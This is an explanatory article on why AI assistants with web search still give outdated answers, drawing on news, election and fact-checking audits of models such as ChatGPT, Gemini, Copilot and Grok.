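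Searching the web to confirm a remembered answer works well if the answer is still true, but if it has changed, the search can turn up old pages that repeat the old answer, as in Walters and colleagues' PayPal example.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes errors by models with web search on multiple-choice questions. Failure to retrieve the right information caused 38.8 per cent of these errors. Another 32.7 per cent came from sources that were on topic but didn't answer the specific question. B's press release would be such a source for a question about the current director.

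The same test included questions with false premises, on which Grok 4 scored 70 per cent and GPT-5 only 19 per cent, barely better than guessing among six options. People's questions often assume something that is out of date. For example, if someone asks what B plans for the institute in 2027 and B has left, the assistant needs to tell them so.

Better sources may improve answers more than better models. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, summarises a study led by Matthew DeVerna that tested leading models on fact-checking. Without documents, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which averages performance over all possible verdicts (1 is perfect). They still did poorly with web search and advanced reasoning, and improved most when the researchers gave them selected, high-quality evidence. Fact-checking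 is a different task from finding the latest fact, but the result suggests that searching the open web corrects stale answers less well than searching an index whose operator controls what goes in.

### Why a search can still end in an old answer

Some stale answers arise because the assistant doesn't search, as probably happened when ChatGPT denied the raid on Venezuela. In the election audit, only a third of the replies without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched. Weaker models might both search less and know less, which may explain some of the gap between replies with and without citations. On the questions about disputed claims, one in six Spanish replies had no links, compared with about 3 per cent of English ones, so Spanish speakers may get stale answers of this kind more often.

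A company may also use less computing power on some questions, which is how the Tow Center explained Perplexity's wrong answer about Venezuela. Companies have the most reason to do this for users who don't pay. The size of this effect is unclear because the EBU and the BBC tested only free versions in 2025, and the election audit used only the default models available without a subscription.

When the assistant does search, it may find an old page and treat it as current. Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. In Arizona, no model got more than 70 per cent of the answers right, and all six scored within 23 points of one another. De la Fuente and colleagues think this suggests that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30 to 83 per cent, which suggests that the information was available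 and some models used it better. The researchers advise election offices to look for outdated pages and PDFs from past elections that are still online.

Outdated pages can also outnumber current ones. When Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked ChatGPT how to trace a lost pension, it recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Many pages recommending the service are probably still online, and few people publish a page to report that a service has closed.

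A model may cite a current page and still give an outdated fact. In an answer to Radio France in May 2025, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot made the same kind of error in its answer about the Pope. A better search engine would not have prevented either error, because the models failed to use the correct information on the pages they cited.

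Publishers can block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. This could leave an assistant with older copies or other sites' accounts, but documented cases of blocking causing a stale answer are hard to find. Even with access, an assistant can answer incorrectly. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test that included articles from publishers with licensing deals, in which ChatGPT's search failed completely 57 per cent of the time.

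### Fewer stale answers, or less visible ones

There is fairly good evidence that the strongest models now give stale answers less often. In one audit, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of questions about rules that change often, and few English replies from models other than DeepSeek were outdated. Developers have since released newer models, so the rate of stale answers may now be even lower.

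Assistants with search rarely decline to answer, so users get fewer signs that the assistant might be wrong and that they should look elsewhere. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard found that refusals fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to none a year later.

Links don't reliably show whether an answer is good. The election audit showed that a complete lack of citations is a bad sign, but having more of them means little. Gemini cited 2,648 sources and GPT-5.5 only 867, and these two gave the most accurate answers in the audit. Readers would have to open the links and check their dates, and many may not, since just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

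The share of people who use AI assistants for news rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026, according to Reuters Institute surveys. If each person asks as many questions as before, the rate of stale answers would have to fall by 30 per cent to keep the total the same.

Elections are also a favourable subject for assistants, because officials, journalists and voter groups publish a great deal about them. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that assistants may do worse on public matters that attract less attention. When a small institute changes director, for example, the only current source may be a page on its website.
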